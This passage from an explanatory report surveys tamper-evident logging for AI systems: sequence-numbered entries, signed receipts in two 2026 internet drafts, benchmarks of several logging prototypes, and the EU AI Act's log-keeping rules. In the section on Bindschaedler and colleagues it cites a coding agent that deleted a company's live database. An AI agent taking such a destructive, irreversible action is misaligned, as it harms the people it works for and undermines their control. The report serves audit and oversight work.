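Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and say their system does not aim for completeness. Zhang claims completeness for PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a user's computer. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and other software. The claim covers only actions that pass through PunkGo, and Zhang assumes that the program works correctly. Someone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo and rebuild the tree.

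Run numbers help if the software logs each one when the request arrives, before the model runs, and adds the verdict in a later entry. If the provider drops an unwelcome verdict, its number stays in the log without one. Crashes have the same effect, so the auditor should ask for an explanation of each number without a verdict. The provider could still send some requests to a copy of the model whose runs aren't numbered.

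To catch that, the verifier needs evidence that the provider doesn't control. The provider can, for example, return a signed receipt with each answer. The receipt should contain the run number, digests of the request and answer, and a promise to add the entry to the log by a deadline. Certificate Transparency logs make a similar promise for certificates. After the deadline, the customer can ask for the inclusion path. If the provider can't produce one, the customer can show others the signed promise that the provider broke.

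Suppose 1% of customers check their receipts, independently of what the model told them. The chance that at least one affected customer notices is 95% if the provider leaves out 300 entries, but only about 10% if it leaves out ten. A customer already in a dispute will certainly look for her entry, so a missing entry is more likely to be noticed in the argument over the sick note than in these examples.

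But customers don't all have the same reasons to check. Someone whose honest request the model refused may well complain, while someone who received a forged note will probably keep quiet. The provider would benefit most from losing the records of forged notes. An auditor can therefore use ordinary accounts to send requests, including some the model is likely to allow by mistake, and keep the receipts.

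Billing records give a separate count of requests. If the provider charged for 10,412 requests on a day when its log gained 10,397 entries, it should explain the difference of 15. Some differences will have innocent causes, such as the billing system counting a repeated request twice. The company that hosts the provider's computers may also have network records, which the provider can't easily alter, but these are less precise because one connection can carry many requests. Replacing a real log entry with an invented one wouldn't change the number of entries, so neither comparison would reveal it, but the customer's receipt would.

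### Two internet drafts on receipts

Two 2026 proposals describe receipts in detail. Like Kamimura's draft on refusals, both are individual drafts for the Internet Engineering Task Force, with no formal standing. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires within six months. The label "Standards Track" on the first page reflects only the author's intention.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a series of signed statements, each containing a digest of the one before. They cover the training data, the weights, any compressed version of the weights, and the computer that runs the model. The last statement comes with each answer and includes digests of the request, answer and weights, along with the time and a sequence number. If two customers held different answers with the same sequence number from the same deployment, they could show that the provider's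 numbering was wrong.

Sharif writes that a provider that signs a statement linking an output to an input can't later deny having generated that output for that input, but the signature shows only that the provider signed the statement.

The rules for keys also make old receipts harder to use. Sharif recommends replacing the key that signs answers at least once a month, and removing the old key from the provider's public list after a grace period of about 30 days. A customer who wanted to check a March receipt in October would have to get the key from the provider's archive. If the provider reports the key as stolen, customers must reject everything signed with it, so a provider could disown a receipt by making a false report. A customer can guard against this by saving the public key with the receipt and having an outside service timestamp both while the key is valid.

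Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, borrows from the methods that mail servers use to detect forged senders. The receipt is called a provenance seal, although its time comes from the provider's own clock. The exchange works as follows:

1. The customer's software sends a new random number of at least 128 bits with the request.
2. The provider signs that number, a digest of the request, the model's name, the time and the exact bytes of the answer.
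3. The customer's software looks up the provider's public key in a signed register, then checks the signature and the random number.

The random number is a nonce, like the one in a timestamp request, and prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one. The digest of the request protects against someone between the customer and the provider who changes the question and returns the provider's signed answer to the changed version. Flores treats a mismatch as something to report, since software between the two often adds instructions for ordinary reasons.

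The register also shows whether the provider has declared that it signs every answer. If it has, a missing signature breaks a public commitment, and the customer's software can detect the breach. The customer learns nothing this way about other people's requests, because the random numbers aren't consecutive and can't reveal gaps. A provider could combine the two drafts by adding Sharif's sequence number to Flores's receipt. It would also need to add a digest of its system prompt, because the request digest covers only what the provider received.

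Flores states that a valid signature doesn't show that the named model did the computation. A provider can sign a false model name, but the customer then holds lasting evidence of who made the claim.

Sharif's draft expired on 2 October 2026, and Flores's expires on 8 February 2027.

### Answering before the entry is safe

An honest provider can also lose entries in a power cut. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory before saving it to disk. If the power fails after the provider has answered a customer but before the entry is saved, the log may not contain that answer.

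*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a logging program built around this problem. The program applies a fixed policy to each request, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. In its buffered mode, it returns the receipt before the entry is safely on disk and notes this in the receipt. In its other two modes, it waits for the operating system to report that the entry is saved before returning the receipt.

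In Beshane's main test, with four requests in progress at a time, applying the policy without a log took about one microsecond. Buffered logging raised the median to 142 microseconds, at about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for the disk raised it to 16 milliseconds, at about 240 requests a second. Much of that delay was queueing, because the program saves one entry at a time to keep the numbers in order. With one request in progress, the wait was about four milliseconds.

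Even at 240 requests a second, the program could handle about 20 million requests a day, so a provider that receives 10,000 a day has ample time to wait for each write. A much larger service could save many entries in a single write and then send all their receipts. Customers would wait slightly longer, but the receipts would still be accurate.

Beshane's program stops if it can't write an entry, since carrying on would leave a gap. When it restarts, it checks that the sequence numbers are complete. If a customer's software repeats a request under the same identifier, the program returns the original decision and doesn't add a second entry to the log. These rules deal with accidents, but a provider that controls the signing key can still drop recent entries before including them in a signed root, keep two versions of the log, or restore an older copy of the whole disk.

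An earlier paper by Beshane reported performance that the released prototype couldn't reproduce. The new version leaves out a cryptographic proof that was unconnected to the policy decisions, and it includes digests of the source code and raw data with its measurements. That makes the results easier to check, although they still come from one author and one computer.

### Logging systems from 2026

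| System | What it records | Median time per entry, unless noted | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues, January | Changes to a model, approvals, and details of requests | No figures | A working example |
| Zhang, February | An agent's actions on a personal computer | Under 1.3 milliseconds | The author's own attacks and timings |
| Nakrani | The steps from source documents to a conclusion | 22 microseconds (best of repeated runs) | Artificial events on one processor core |
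| Beshane, August | Policy decisions about requests | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds if saved first | One fixed policy on one computer |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, September | An agent's actions and their effects | 48 microseconds | Mostly artificial events on one computer |

These systems are prototypes or small libraries, and the published measurements come from the people who built them. The times can't be used to rank the systems, because each entry involves different work. Most of the times are negligible compared with a model run of a tenth of a second.

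Ojewale and colleagues cover the widest range of events. Their log can record which data a company used to train a model, how the model scored in tests, which system prompt it used and who approved its release. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version was running that day and who had authorised it. The customer group that found a change in the screening model's refusal rate in July could also use such a log to look for a new system prompt or set of weights that week, if the provider had logged the change.

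The software library by Ojewale and colleagues adds a few lines to existing programs. One part records events during training, another records the requests a deployed model receives, and managers use a command-line tool to enter the reasons for their approvals. The entries form a hash chain in an ordinary text file. The library stores digests of requests and answers, which the provider would have to salt. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements.

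Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their system for agents, which may take thousands of actions before anyone notices a problem. They cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. To investigate such a case, people need to know more than the command the agent ran, so each entry has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked, and the results
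- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and other information the agent used
- the versions of the software
- any other agent that requested the action

The log leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues give several reasons, including that its format varies between models and that some model companies may forbid customers to store it.

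The full system adds about 28 microseconds per entry. Their summary gives about 48, but that is the total time, and ordinary logging took 20 microseconds in the same test. Entries grew from 272 to 512 bytes. The median doesn't reflect a longer pause after every hundredth entry, when the program builds a tree and signs a message for the blockchain. This took up to about 30 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases, but the program could do it in the background. In a test on 38 real events from a coding agent, the system added about 14 microseconds per entry.

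Putting a root on the blockchain after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures depend on fees, which change constantly. At 10,000 requests a day, the provider would pay about 23 cents a day on the cheaper network. Collecting 100 entries would take about 14 minutes, so the provider could rewrite up to 14 minutes of its log without contradicting a published root. Publishing a root after every ten entries would reduce that to about a minute and a half and raise the daily cost to $2.30.

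Separate fields also make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one particular safety check in an ordinary log, a keyword search returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the matching field in their own log returned only that entry. They wrote the queries and invented the incidents themselves. Any database with the same fields would probably be as easy to search, even without hashes.

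### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may be longer, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change it.

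These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, which some papers on AI logging, including Zhang's, still give. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

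- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law

A model that screens requests for medical documents probably doesn't belong to either group, unless its verdicts affect people's access to an essential service. The provider in the example may therefore have no duty under these articles to keep a log.

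None of the three articles requires hashing. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could meet the duty to record events with an ordinary log file.

More detailed requirements may come from standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. No harmonised standard for AI logs exists yet, so none requires hashing. The European standards body CEN opened its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* for public comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft.

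The European draft, which includes a section on protecting logs, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", wording it takes from an older security standard. A hash chain alone doesn't establish that a log is accurate or complete. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a log could record that a scheduled safety check didn't happen.

For irreversible harm, the draft would require companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which could take much longer than six months. In the sick-note dispute, the customer made her request on 12 March and the argument began in October. A provider that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted the entry in September.
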